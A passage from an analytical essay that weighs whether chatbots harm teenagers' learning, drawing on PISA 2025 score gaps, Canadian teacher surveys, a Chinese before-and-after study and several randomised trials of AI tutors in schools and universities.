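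These figures are not strict upper limits either. The gaps come from science scores, and chatbots might do more harm to reading. If the students who took up chatbots would otherwise have done better than their classmates, the gap is smaller than their actual loss. Chatbots could also affect students who don't use them, for example if teachers respond by assigning less written homework. These effects would have to be large to change the result for daily drafting, but they leave the estimate for weekly drafting quite uncertain.

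Comparison with other countries suggests that chatbots have a small effect on scores. Canadians use chatbots less than the OECD average, but Canada's scores fell slightly more than average. If chatbots were behind most of the recent decline, Canada should have lost fewer points than average. However, one country is weak evidence, and the problems with Canada's sample could easily account for a difference of 2 or 3 points.

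### What Canadian teachers report

Teachers see something that PISA doesn't, which is the work that students hand in. The polling firm Leger surveyed teachers of grades 6 to 12 across Canada for the Fraser Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and more parental choice of schools. Zwaagstra and MacPherson (2026), in *Survey reveals troubling effects of AI use in schools*, an opinion article, set out four of the results:

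- 42.2% of teachers believe that more than half of their students use AI in homework and other take-home assignments.
- Teachers estimate, on average, that 55.9% of students use AI "inappropriately", to do assignments for them.
- 78.6% have noticed that some students' take-home work differs in quality from their work in class, with the work in class being worse.
- Of the teachers who have noticed this difference, 90.9% say that it has been growing.

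The last percentage refers only to the 78.6% of teachers, so about 71% of all those surveyed have noticed a growing difference, which is still a large majority.

The first two results are hard to reconcile. Only 42.2% of teachers think that more than half of their students use AI at all, yet teachers estimate on average that 55.9% of students use it inappropriately. Both results are possible only if some teachers gave extreme answers. For example, if the other 57.8% of teachers put inappropriate use at 30% on average, the 42.2% would have to put it at 91%. More likely, the 55.9% refers only to students who use AI, or many teachers answered "don't know" to the first question. Until that is clear, the 55.9% should not be quoted as the share of Canadian students who cheat.

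The growing difference between homework and classwork is the most informative result, because teachers can compare two pieces of work by the same student. It suggests that many students now get more help with their homework, and a chatbot is the obvious source. Zwaagstra and MacPherson acknowledge that some students had help at home long before AI. They also argue that students who rely too heavily on AI will not build knowledge or learn to write well.

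The survey does not show this, though it may be true. The difference between homework and classwork grows if classwork gets worse, but it also grows if homework improves while classwork stays the same, in which case students have learned no less than before. To find out which happened, one would need to compare students' unaided work with similar work from before 2022. Even then, a teacher could not easily separate the effect of chatbots from those of the pandemic or phones.

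Teachers' estimates of how many students use AI are also guesses, since most of that use happens at home. Teachers may miss students who edit the output well and wrongly suspect students who simply write well. PISA's figures have a different weakness, since students may be reluctant to admit using AI. Still, the two sources are compatible. If 77% of Canadian 15-year-olds use a chatbot for schoolwork at some point in the year, teachers who think more than half of their students use AI are probably right about that age group.

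In KPMG's poll, 89% of educators agreed that students may be developing problematic habits "without proper guidance". It would be difficult to disagree with a statement qualified by both "may" and "without proper guidance". The students' answers are more revealing because they report both benefit and harm. Among students, 81% said that AI had helped them understand course material better, and 51% said that their critical thinking had deteriorated since they started using it, so at least 32% said both. A student could well be right about both, but people are poor judges of how much they have learned, and the poll did not test them.

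The Canadian Teachers' Federation, the national body for teachers' unions, has surveyed more than 6,200 teachers about AI. Like the Leger survey, this one measures what teachers think, not what students have learned. The federation's *AI policy brief* (2026) calls for federal regulation and warns that educational technology companies exploit students' data, often without their consent. The Fraser Institute and the federation seldom agree about schools, so their shared concern about AI carries some weight. But the brief's argument for regulation is based largely on privacy and commercial pressure, and it would hold even if chatbots had no effect on test scores.

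## Why lower scores among heavy users do not show that chatbots caused them

The estimates of Canada's losses assumed that chatbots cause the score gap between heavy users and other students. But PISA could have found the same gap even if chatbots had no effect, because weaker students may use them more. Other differences between the groups could also widen the gap, or narrow it and hide part of any harm.

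### Struggling students may use chatbots more

A student who finds an essay hard has more reason to hand it to a chatbot than one who finds it easy. If weaker students do this more often, heavy users would have had lower scores even without chatbots. Statisticians call this selection, and here it would make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Half of 1,000 students would score 520 and the other half 480, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. If 10% of the stronger half and 30% of the weaker half are heavy users, there are 50 strong and 150 weak students among the heavy users:

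average of heavy users = (50 × 520 + 150 × 480) ÷ 200 = 490

average of the rest = (450 × 520 + 350 × 480) ÷ 800 = 502.5

Heavy users score 12.5 points lower, and selection accounts for all of it.

Real students differ more than this. If scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, the stronger half averages about 160 points more than the weaker half. Selection alone would then produce the whole 28-point drafting gap if the stronger half included 60% of students who never draft with a chatbot and 42.5% of those who do so daily. That imbalance is clear but not extreme. Nobody knows the true imbalance, because PISA has no scores from before the students used chatbots. The OECD cautions that its results may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it".

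### Why family background is a poor explanation

Heavy users tend to come from wealthier homes than non-users. The OECD suggests that some poorer students lack the devices, stable connection or paid tools to use chatbots regularly. Family wealth therefore does not explain the heavy users' lower scores, and comparing students from similar homes should increase the non-users' lead.

The OECD's index of family background misses some things, such as how much support parents give their children. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* (2026), the sociologist José Saturnino Martínez argues that upper-middle-class parents in Spain have less free time than they used to and give their children less support. A teenager whose educated parents are rarely at home counts as advantaged on the index, but may turn to a chatbot for help that a parent would otherwise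 give. If such students also learn less, the missing support would widen the score gap between heavy chatbot users and other students, and adjusting for the index would not correct for it. PISA asked students about family support, so researchers could test this explanation.

### Motivation, curiosity and schools

Perhaps heavy users are students who don't care about school. That would also make chatbots look worse than they are, but the questionnaire gives little support for it. The OECD compared three traits across the levels of chatbot use:

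| Trait | Summarising, research and drafting | "To help me learn" |
|---|---|---|
| Help seeking | Higher among non-users than infrequent users; among users, generally higher with weekly or daily use | Highest among weekly and daily users |
| Motivation to learn for its own sake | Generally highest among weekly users; about as high among non-users for some tasks, such as summarising and drafting | High among weekly and daily users |
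| Curiosity | Highest among daily users; lower with limited use; mixed among non-users | Highest among daily users; lower with limited use; mixed among non-users |

Hindustan Times concludes that disinterest does not explain the low scores of heavy users. That is a fair reading as far as curiosity goes. Curious students probably learn more than others, so the curiosity of daily users should raise their scores and hide part of any harm that chatbots do.

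The traits do more to explain the low scores of students who use a chatbot once or twice a year. These students are the least curious, and infrequent users generally seek less help. They may be less engaged with school, which would explain low scores that two chatbot conversations a year could hardly cause.

However, a curious student can still be weak at science. Students who often get stuck also have more reason to ask for help, so a high help-seeking score does not rule out difficulty with schoolwork. The heavy users could be willing students who find the work hard, in which case selection would still produce much of the gap. As the OECD points out, it's also unclear whether curious students are drawn to chatbots or chatbots make students more curious. And because students rated both their chatbot use and their own traits, those who tend to pick the most emphatic answer will look like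 curious daily users whether or not they are.

Prior attainment, meaning how well a student was already doing, is the most important thing missing from the data. Differences between schools could also bias the comparison in either direction. The score gap overstates any harm from chatbots if weaker schools set more essays as homework or have looser rules on AI, and understates it if strong schools encourage students to use chatbots. The OECD's scores by frequency of use adjust for each student's background but not for their school. PISA tests many students in each school, so researchers could compare heavy users with non-users at the same school.

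### Inaccurate answers

María del Mar Sánchez Vera, who studies educational technology, notes in the Science Media Centre Spain article that PISA's questions on technology record people's perceptions rather than observations. Random mistakes in the answers usually make the score gap between heavy users and other students look too small, not too large, because they put some students in the wrong group.

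Suppose the true averages are 509 for students who never draft with a chatbot and 481 for those who do so daily. If one in ten students in each reported group really belongs in the other, the reported averages would be 506.2 and 483.8, and the gap would shrink from 28 points to 22.4. Heavy users who deny using chatbots would also shrink the gap if their scores are typical of heavy users.

Careless answers to the questionnaire can create a score gap between daily drafters and students who answer "never". According to the OECD's report, which Hong quotes, the share of "hasty readers", who read too fast and answer wrongly, was nearly twice as high in 2025 as in 2018. Some of them probably rush through the questionnaire as well. If 5% of students chose among the five answers at random, each answer would receive 1% of all students. Daily drafters are only about 11% of students, so roughly one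 in 11 of them would be careless. If 35% of students said "never", one in 35 of that group would be. If careless students scored 100 points less than the others, they would lower the daily average by about 9 points and the "never" average by about 3, creating a 6-point gap even if the other students in both groups had the same average score.

The rate of careless answering in this example is a guess, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Determining it would require records of actual chatbot use.

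### Which came first?

Low marks may lead students to use chatbots, as when a student starts using one after failing a test. This reverse causation would also make the score gap between heavy users and other students larger than any harm chatbots cause. Similarly, school systems where phone bans were more common in 2025 tended to have lower science scores. The OECD suggests that struggling systems may have introduced the bans as a remedy, and it does not conclude that bans lower scores.

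Low scores can be both a cause and an effect of heavy chatbot use. Hong describes a feedback loop in which weak readers fail to notice when a chatbot is wrong, and then lose reading practice by relying on it. In that case, researchers can't tell from a single survey how much of the score gap chatbot use caused.

The timing suggests that chatbots are unlikely to account for the whole drafting gap, which is equivalent to 1.4 years of schooling. Chatbots had been available for less than three years when the students took the test. To fall that far behind, a student who had drafted with one almost daily since the launch of ChatGPT would have had to lose about half of the science learning expected in that time. A student who started a year before the test would have had to learn nothing all year and forget some earlier material. With the OECD's older conversion of 30 points a year, the loss for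 the earliest users is closer to a third, which is more plausible. But many students started later, so some of the gap probably existed before they began using chatbots.

### The best case for harm

The best argument that chatbots lowered the scores is that the gaps are largest where a chatbot replaces the student's own reading or writing, smaller for research and smallest for "to help me learn". Lost practice would produce this order, but general differences between users and non-users, such as family wealth, would not obviously do so. The OECD argues in its *Foreword* to the results that learning requires a mental struggle with new material, just as fitness requires doing sport instead of watching it.

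But selection could produce the same order. Summaries are most useful to students who find reading difficult, and drafts to those who find writing difficult, while strong readers have less need of either. Looking up a new topic is useful to almost everyone, so it should attract a more typical mix of students. "To help me learn" may attract students who are keen to improve. The OECD's finding that frequent users in this category seek more help than non-users fits that explanation.

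Researchers could also compare reading and mathematics scores in the existing PISA data. If students who summarise with a chatbot lose reading practice, their deficit should be larger in reading than in mathematics. A deficit of the same size in both subjects would point to general weakness. Even a larger reading deficit would not prove that chatbots caused it, because poor readers have the most reason to ask for summaries. To account for this, researchers would have to compare students who read equally well before they started using chatbots for summaries.

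### How experts have interpreted the results

The OECD's written analysis is more cautious than some of its director's remarks. The chapter states that the results do not necessarily imply that AI harms science performance. Yet *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hannon, quotes the director, Schleicher, as saying, "Technology erodes precisely the kind of capabilities it seeks to build". Schleicher may have been drawing on other research, but PISA does not establish this. According to Hannon, he also said there was evidence that phone bans help to halt the decline in learning, but the OECD chapter found no link between the spread of bans since 2022 and changes in countries' average science or reading scores.

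Sánchez Vera disagrees with Schleicher's remark and argues that the PISA data cannot show that AI contributes to poorer performance, because the questions are too general. A student who checks a chatbot's errors under supervision could give the same answer as one who has it do the homework. This objection is sound, but Sánchez Vera then calls the teacher's intent and the design of the task the determining factor, which is also a causal claim that the data cannot support.

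Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe, a sociologist at the University of Zaragoza, goes further in the same Science Media Centre Spain article. She argues that neither phones nor AI can explain why reading scores in Spain fell by 33 points among students from better-off families and by 15 among the most disadvantaged. The argument is weak for AI because better-off students across the OECD tend to use chatbots more, so a steeper fall among them is roughly what one would expect if chatbots did harm. Íñiguez Berrozpe also cites the strong results of Estonia, Japan and Korea, where technology is widespread. But students in Estonia and Japan use chatbots relatively little for schoolwork, so their results provide little evidence about heavy use.

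These critics are right that PISA does not prove harm, but it does not rule harm out either. Several of the possible errors would make any harm look smaller, not larger.

### What earlier scores for the same students can add

With scores from before and after students took up chatbots, researchers could compare changes instead of levels:

estimated effect = change in users' scores − change in non-users' scores

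In the example of 1,000 students, the heavy users would have averaged 490 both before and after chatbots existed. Neither group's average would have changed, so the 12.5-point gap would disappear from the estimate. The method works if users' and non-users' scores would have changed by the same amount without chatbots, which is easier to believe if their scores rose and fell together before anyone started using them.

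Strömberg, Lei and Wu used this method in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), with records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025, the local education authority asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it. The researchers matched the answers with up to three school years of monthly closed-book exams, and with homework from a platform that recorded when students opened and submitted each assignment.

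Before they started using AI, students who later took it up scored only about 0.2% higher than students who never did, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. Within six months of starting, users' exam scores had fallen by 20% of the average for students not using AI, while the scores of those who never started stayed level. Users' homework scores rose by 18%, and their time on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes.

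This result can't be due to weaker students taking up AI, because the users were not weaker to begin with. The top third of students were 3 percentage points more likely than the bottom third to take it up. Misremembered starting dates are also unlikely to explain the result. Students who gave too late a date would have started falling behind before it, and the researchers found no such decline.

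A sudden setback is harder to rule out. A student who falls ill or loses interest may start using AI and do worse in exams at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reasoned that if this were common, many students without AI would also show falls of more than 20% within six months, but only five did. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* (2026), losses also rose with use, from about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

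This is much better evidence of harm than PISA's, but it comes from one county, and nobody assigned AI to students at random. Students reported using AI most in mathematics (66%) and English (55%), compared with 30% to 40% in other subjects. Yet the biggest losses, averaging 27%, were in social science subjects such as politics and geography, compared with 17% in English. Homework may matter more in subjects that require a lot of memorising, but the result is still puzzling, because if students lose most where they hand over most work, the loss should have been larger in English than in social science.

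The Chinese results can be compared very roughly with PISA. The high school and college entrance exams are more like PISA than the monthly tests are, because they cover several years of material. By June 2025, AI users overall had lost about 7% on these entrance exams. For the college exam, an 18% loss equals 1.3 standard deviations, so 7% is about half of one. The researchers note that monthly exam effects, measured in standard deviations, look about twice as large when averaged across subjects as they would in a single subject. If that also holds for the entrance exams, the loss is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 25 points on PISA's scale. The PISA equivalent is probably smaller, since scores vary less within one county than across the OECD. Still, an effect of this size would account for much of the gap between users and non-users in PISA.

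Even light users lost a little in China, whereas in PISA weekly users of a chatbot "to help me learn" did as well as non-users. Differences in how students used the tools, or selection in PISA of the kind the Chinese study was able to check, could explain this.

### Benjamin Riley's defence of the causal reading

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, relies on the Chinese study to argue that AI is harming students on a large scale. Riley published *The 50 Percent Problem* in August 2026, before the PISA results came out, and a revised version in the magazine Education Next in September. Riley therefore defends the causal claim itself, but not the use of PISA as evidence for it.

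Riley's summary overstates the size of the harm. In both versions of the essay, Riley writes that "overall student performance" fell by 24% and 18%, but those figures are for students who had started using AI at least two years before the entrance exams. The average loss among all users was about 7%. In the August version, Riley also writes that about half of all students had fully outsourced their homework. In the revised version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), this becomes about half of AI users after five months, which would be about 40% of all students.

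Riley is more convincing about homework time. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, had objected that AI users do as well as, or better than, other students who study for the same amount of time. Riley replies that if AI harms students by letting them skip their homework, a comparison that holds homework time constant will miss the harm. Richards's comparison tests only whether AI harms students who still do the work, and Strömberg and colleagues found that it harms them little.

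But few AI users may keep up their homework time for long. Strömberg told Riley that, more than five months after adopting AI, only four students spent over 65 minutes on homework, about the average for non-users. Some of the AI users who kept up their homework time may have been new to the tools and not yet had time to fall behind, so their good exam results are weak evidence that careful use is safe.

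Riley concludes that AI is "fundamentally harmful" to learning. The Chinese data can't support such a general claim, because they cover only teenagers using tools they chose themselves, mostly without supervision. The data don't show what would happen if the tool refused to give answers, or if a teacher controlled its use in a classroom.

A similar Canadian study would need the same students' scores from before and after they started using chatbots, with the earlier scores perhaps coming from provincial tests in earlier grades. It would also need the date each student started and, ideally, records of what they asked the chatbot to do. Randomised trials can also separate cause from selection, because chance decides who gets the chatbot.

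## What happens when students are given a chatbot at random

Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots in schools and universities in countries including Turkey, Nigeria and the United States, with mixed results. Students learned less when a chatbot did their practice for them, but often learned more when a teacher or researcher organised how they used it. None of these trials followed teenagers using an ordinary chatbot unsupervised at home, which is mostly what Dubé's claim is about.

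### What random assignment adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 students, weaker students used chatbots more, and that alone created a gap of 12.5 points. A coin toss prevents this. If it decides who gets a chatbot, each group will have about 250 of the stronger students and 250 of the weaker ones, and the two averages will start out nearly equal. The groups will also be similar in curiosity, parental support and everything else that nobody thought to measure, which statistical adjustment cannot guarantee. The effect is then a simple difference:

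effect of offering a chatbot = average score of students offered one − average score of the others

The word "offering" matters because some students ignore the tool. Researchers usually count them anyway, since leaving them out would bring selection back in.

Chance can still make the groups unequal. With 500 students in each group and a standard deviation of 100 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 12 points about one time in twenty. The risk is greater when researchers assign whole classes or teachers, as in many of these trials, because with fewer units to assign, differences between students are less likely to balance out.

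Every trial uses its own test, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations. On the PISA scale, 0.2 standard deviations is very roughly 20 points.

### Two GPT-4 tutors in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025.

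Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so students who had understood the practice had a good chance of solving it. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes used their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, which was instructed to help with the problem and do as the student asked. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told the model to ask what the student had tried, give small hints and never reveal the full solution.

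These are the average scores, calculated from the textbook group's averages and the estimated effects that Bastani and colleagues report:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, which amounts to 17% because the starting point was low. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.35, so the harm is fairly well established, but how large it is remains uncertain.

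GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did not do measurably better than those with a textbook in the exam, which they took without the chatbot. The margin of error for this difference runs from a loss of about 0.1 standard deviations to a slightly smaller gain. The safeguards largely avoided the harm.

GPT Base may have done harm because students copied its answers and skipped the thinking, or because it made mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues favour copying as the explanation, because students most often just asked for the answer, and GPT Base's errors of reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam problem.

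For problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 marks, compared with 5.4 overall. Taken at face value, the chatbot's errors account for about a third of the harm and something else, probably copying, accounts for the rest. But the margin of error around the 3.5 marks includes zero, so this split is only suggestive.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and chatbots in late 2026 rarely get school mathematics wrong. Most of the harm from chatbot errors should therefore be gone, but the harm from copying answers may remain.

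Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This is a reason to be careful with polls like KPMG's, in which most students said AI helped them understand their courses.

### Trials in which students learned more

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank team (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) found clear gains from an after-school programme in Nigeria. The participants, who were chosen at random, were in their first year of senior secondary school. They practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

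Participants scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final assessment. Besides English, it covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which six weeks with a chatbot would naturally improve. On English alone, De Simone and colleagues report a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, still a large effect for such a short programme. Because participants also got extra hours of organised study, the trial shows that the programme worked but not how much of the gain a teacher with a textbook could have produced in the same hours.

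In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Harvard physics lecturers Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared their AI tutor with a stronger alternative, a class in which students solved problems together under an instructor. The 194 students had one lesson of each kind, in consecutive weeks in autumn 2023. Because every student tried both, differences in ability between students could not favour either method.

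The course team had written detailed instructions for each AI lesson, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *AI la facultate* that the typical gain over students' prior knowledge was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and that students spent 49 minutes on it compared with about 60 in class. Students took the test after single lessons, so the result is weak evidence of what they remembered at the end of the term.

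Some students learned more with chatbots even without a carefully built lesson. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. In the March version of the paper, they put the gain on later unaided tests at 0.25 standard deviations. A smaller gain remained after a week.

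The effect lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. That pattern fits Dubé's argument about lost practice, but students seem to have chosen how to use the tool, so those who chose tutoring may have been better learners anyway. Unlike with homework, students also worked for a set time under supervision, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. At home, they could have spent the saved time on something else.

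In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, a German team (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with a reward for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Contrary to the usual advice about safeguards, students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own. Restrictions therefore do not always help, at least for adults with a reason to learn the material.

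### Newer trials with secondary students

Teenagers may have less self-control than university students, so trials in secondary schools are more relevant to the McGill claim. There are fewer of them, and several recent ones did not compare a chatbot with ordinary study.

In Britain, the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 students aged 13 to 15. When students got stuck in mathematics, Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted replies, and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The 74's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports that students who received these replies solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students who chatted only with human tutors. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with few or no changes, and five of 3,617 messages contained factual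 errors.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial as exploratory, and Eedi was testing its own service. The trial is good evidence that a specialised model can draft useful explanations, but it provides no evidence about chatbots used without an adult reading every message.

In *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, Jake Hofman, a researcher at Microsoft, describes a trial in seven secondary schools in England that had a less favourable result. More than 400 students read two short history passages, one using only a chatbot and the other while taking notes, with or without a chatbot. Three days later, they remembered and understood more of the passage they had taken notes on. Yet many had found the chatbot more helpful than note-taking.

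Over 90% of students used the chatbot to understand the text better, for example by asking about Mandela's life, so laziness doesn't explain the result. But the test did not cover that kind of background, and about a quarter of the students who had both tools copied the chatbot's text into their notes. The result is useful for the PISA question on summarising because it suggests that students lose something when they stop making notes themselves, even if they are curious and want to learn.

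Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested how to choose the next problem for students using an AI tutor. Nearly 800 high school students in Taiwan took a five-month online Python programming course, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. All of them had a tutor that did not give away answers. Half worked through problems in a fixed order, while software chose the next problem for the others based on how they were doing.

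The students with personalised problems scored higher on the final exam. The researchers converted the difference into six to nine months of schooling, though Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, called the conversion imperfect. Since every student had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether students did better with it than without it. But it supports Dubé's point that students are not good at planning their own lessons. Chung likewise observed that students usually don't know what to ask.

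Chatbots can also affect students through their teachers. In spring 2025, some of the researchers from the first Turkish trial and new colleagues randomly chose which of 193 teachers in a Turkish private school chain would get an AI assistant. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes the results for the teachers' students, who numbered more than 2,800. After ten weeks, students whose teachers had the assistant found lessons less interesting and enjoyable. Their exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among students of teachers whose classes had done poorly before. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial tested this assistant, not AI in general.

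### A course chatbot that lowered grades at Maryland

Jing Liu and colleagues ran a trial of an AI tutoring chatbot at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Their working paper, *The effects of course-integrated AI tutoring on student performance and engagement*, appeared in October 2026. In a December 2026 newsletter, *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, L O L G O P (2026) reported that grades fell even among students who had never used the chatbot.

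Randomly selected instructors got the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and drew on each course's readings, slides and lecture transcripts. According to Playtech, a comparison of 1,353 students found that those in classes with the assistant had final grades 4.12 points lower, on a scale of 100, than others taking the same courses. For the whole sample, the estimated loss was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant.

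Only 14.6% of the students who had access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those did so in a single session. This makes the loss hard to explain. If a tool harms only those who use it, the average harm to each user is:

effect per user = effect of offering the tool ÷ share of students who use it

If the average loss of 4.12 points came entirely from the 14.6% of students who used the assistant, those students would have lost about 28 points out of 100 on average. A handful of questions to a study assistant could not plausibly have done that. Either the offer also affected students who ignored the assistant, or something else lowered the grades.

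Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author, suggested in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that having the assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable and then turn to other AI tools. Students with access also spent less time on the course website and may have gone to office hours less. If Rice is right, the trial is evidence against unguided chatbot use in general. But testing this would require records of how much students used ChatGPT and similar tools.

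The lower grades may also be due to chance. The trial had many students but only 30 instructors, and it measured final grades, which depend on each instructor's assessments, rather than scores on a common exam. If a few stricter markers happened to be in the group with the assistant, grades there would have been lower anyway. The significant result also comes from the smaller comparison. The Maryland trial therefore gives reason to think a course chatbot may not help, but it is weaker evidence that one does harm.

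L O L G O P lists the purposes of 3,460 student requests to the assistant. Students wanted direct answers, facts, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of them, practice or test preparation in 11.3%, and feedback on their own attempt in just 0.7%. The assistant had a guided tutoring mode, but instructors had to switch it on, and only two instructors had it on at the end of the term.

### Chatbots that instructors designed themselves

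A month after the Maryland paper, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from another large trial. The researchers invited instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and involved 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics courses. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who helped lead the first Turkish trial, are co-authors.

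The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools at once and which would wait a term. Many instructors built coaches that answered with questions, or tutors for practice and exam preparation, and some had students interview simulated business partners. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

To measure learning, Li and colleagues used supervised exams, mostly on paper. They compared each class with earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor:

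estimated effect = change in classes with the new tools − change in waiting classes

The estimated gain was 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59, a range that runs from a small effect to a very large one. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median gain of 0.10 in randomised trials of school programmes.

There are some reasons for caution. The researchers dropped ten class-terms in which students could have used AI during the exam, which was sensible but not planned in advance. Students in classes with the tools could withhold their individual results, and weaker students may have done so more often. That probably matters little, because the gain was still 0.26 when the researchers used class averages, which included everyone. A bigger concern is that instructors who spend weeks designing a new tool may teach with more energy. Some instructors said many students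 had used the tool only once, so part of the gain may come from better teaching.

Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools. They may be right, but no class in their trial received a standard chatbot, so they could not compare the two approaches directly.

### Why the trials disagree

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. Effects are in standard deviations unless it gives another unit.

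| Trial | What students with AI had | What the others had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practice with a chatbot that gave answers | Practice with textbook and notes | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practice with a chatbot that gave hints | Practice with textbook and notes | −0.01 |
| De Simone and colleagues | Six-week after-school programme | No programme | +0.23 in English |
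| Kestin and colleagues | Lesson planned by the course team | Active class with an instructor | +0.8 points on the test |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary AI tools for a timed essay | Same task without AI | +0.25 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook and AI tutor | Textbook only | +0.23 |
| Liu and colleagues (Maryland) | Optional course assistant | Same courses without it | −2.9 to −4.1 grade points |
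| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by the instructor | Same kind of course, tools a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Much depends on what the chatbot replaced. In Turkey, the students without it solved problems on their own, which is a good way to learn mathematics, so a chatbot that solved the problems took away valuable practice. In Nigeria, the comparison students had no extra lessons, and almost any decent programme can improve on that. Few programmes can improve on well-designed practice. Harvard is the exception, since the AI lesson beat a class that was already good.

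Guidance seems to matter too. Students in Nigeria, at Harvard and in the 19 universities used AI in planned ways, whereas Maryland's students had an optional tool and little advice. These trials also differ in subject, age group and test, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of guidance. A trial with about 300 economics students in Chile tested guidance more directly. Before the final exam, the researcher gave a randomly chosen group advice on using a chatbot to learn. The advice improved learning, according to *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, published by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

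Even so, a well-designed tutor does not guarantee a gain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference in performance when university students in a marketing course had a chatbot that drew on their course materials. UMass Amherst reports a similar result from an economics course with structured AI use, but it compared only 29 students in one section with 28 in another. With groups that small, researchers would miss a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations more than four times in five.

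### How little good evidence there is

These trials are a small part of a large literature. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a 2026 Stanford review cited by L O L G O P, covered about 800 studies of AI in schools. Only 20 of them could establish cause and effect. The rest can show how students use AI or what teachers think of it, but not whether it changed what anyone learned.

The newsletter calls the causal results "the opposite of impressive". Its main example is that students who practised with general chatbots did worse in closed-book tests than those who used textbooks, as happened in Turkey. It says the review was more positive about AI that supports teachers, for instance by reducing preparation time. The Turkish trial with 193 teachers, released in June, gives some reason for doubt there too.

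Weak studies do more damage when researchers combine them. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 51 studies of ChatGPT. They concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance. Within a month, readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times.

The journal has since retracted the paper, as described in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). The editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in its conclusions, and the authors did not respond to the journal. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that researchers could have run, reviewed and pooled dozens of good studies within two and a half years of ChatGPT's launch. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had already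 criticised the paper for including studies from low-quality journals.

Pooling results also hides the difference between doing a task and learning from it. Bastani and colleagues' trial would have counted as a 48% gain for plain GPT-4 if they had measured only practice scores. Li and colleagues point out that some studies test students while they can still use AI. The retraction removes one of the most widely shared reasons for thinking ChatGPT is helpful, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmful.

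### Would Canadian teenagers at home get the same results?

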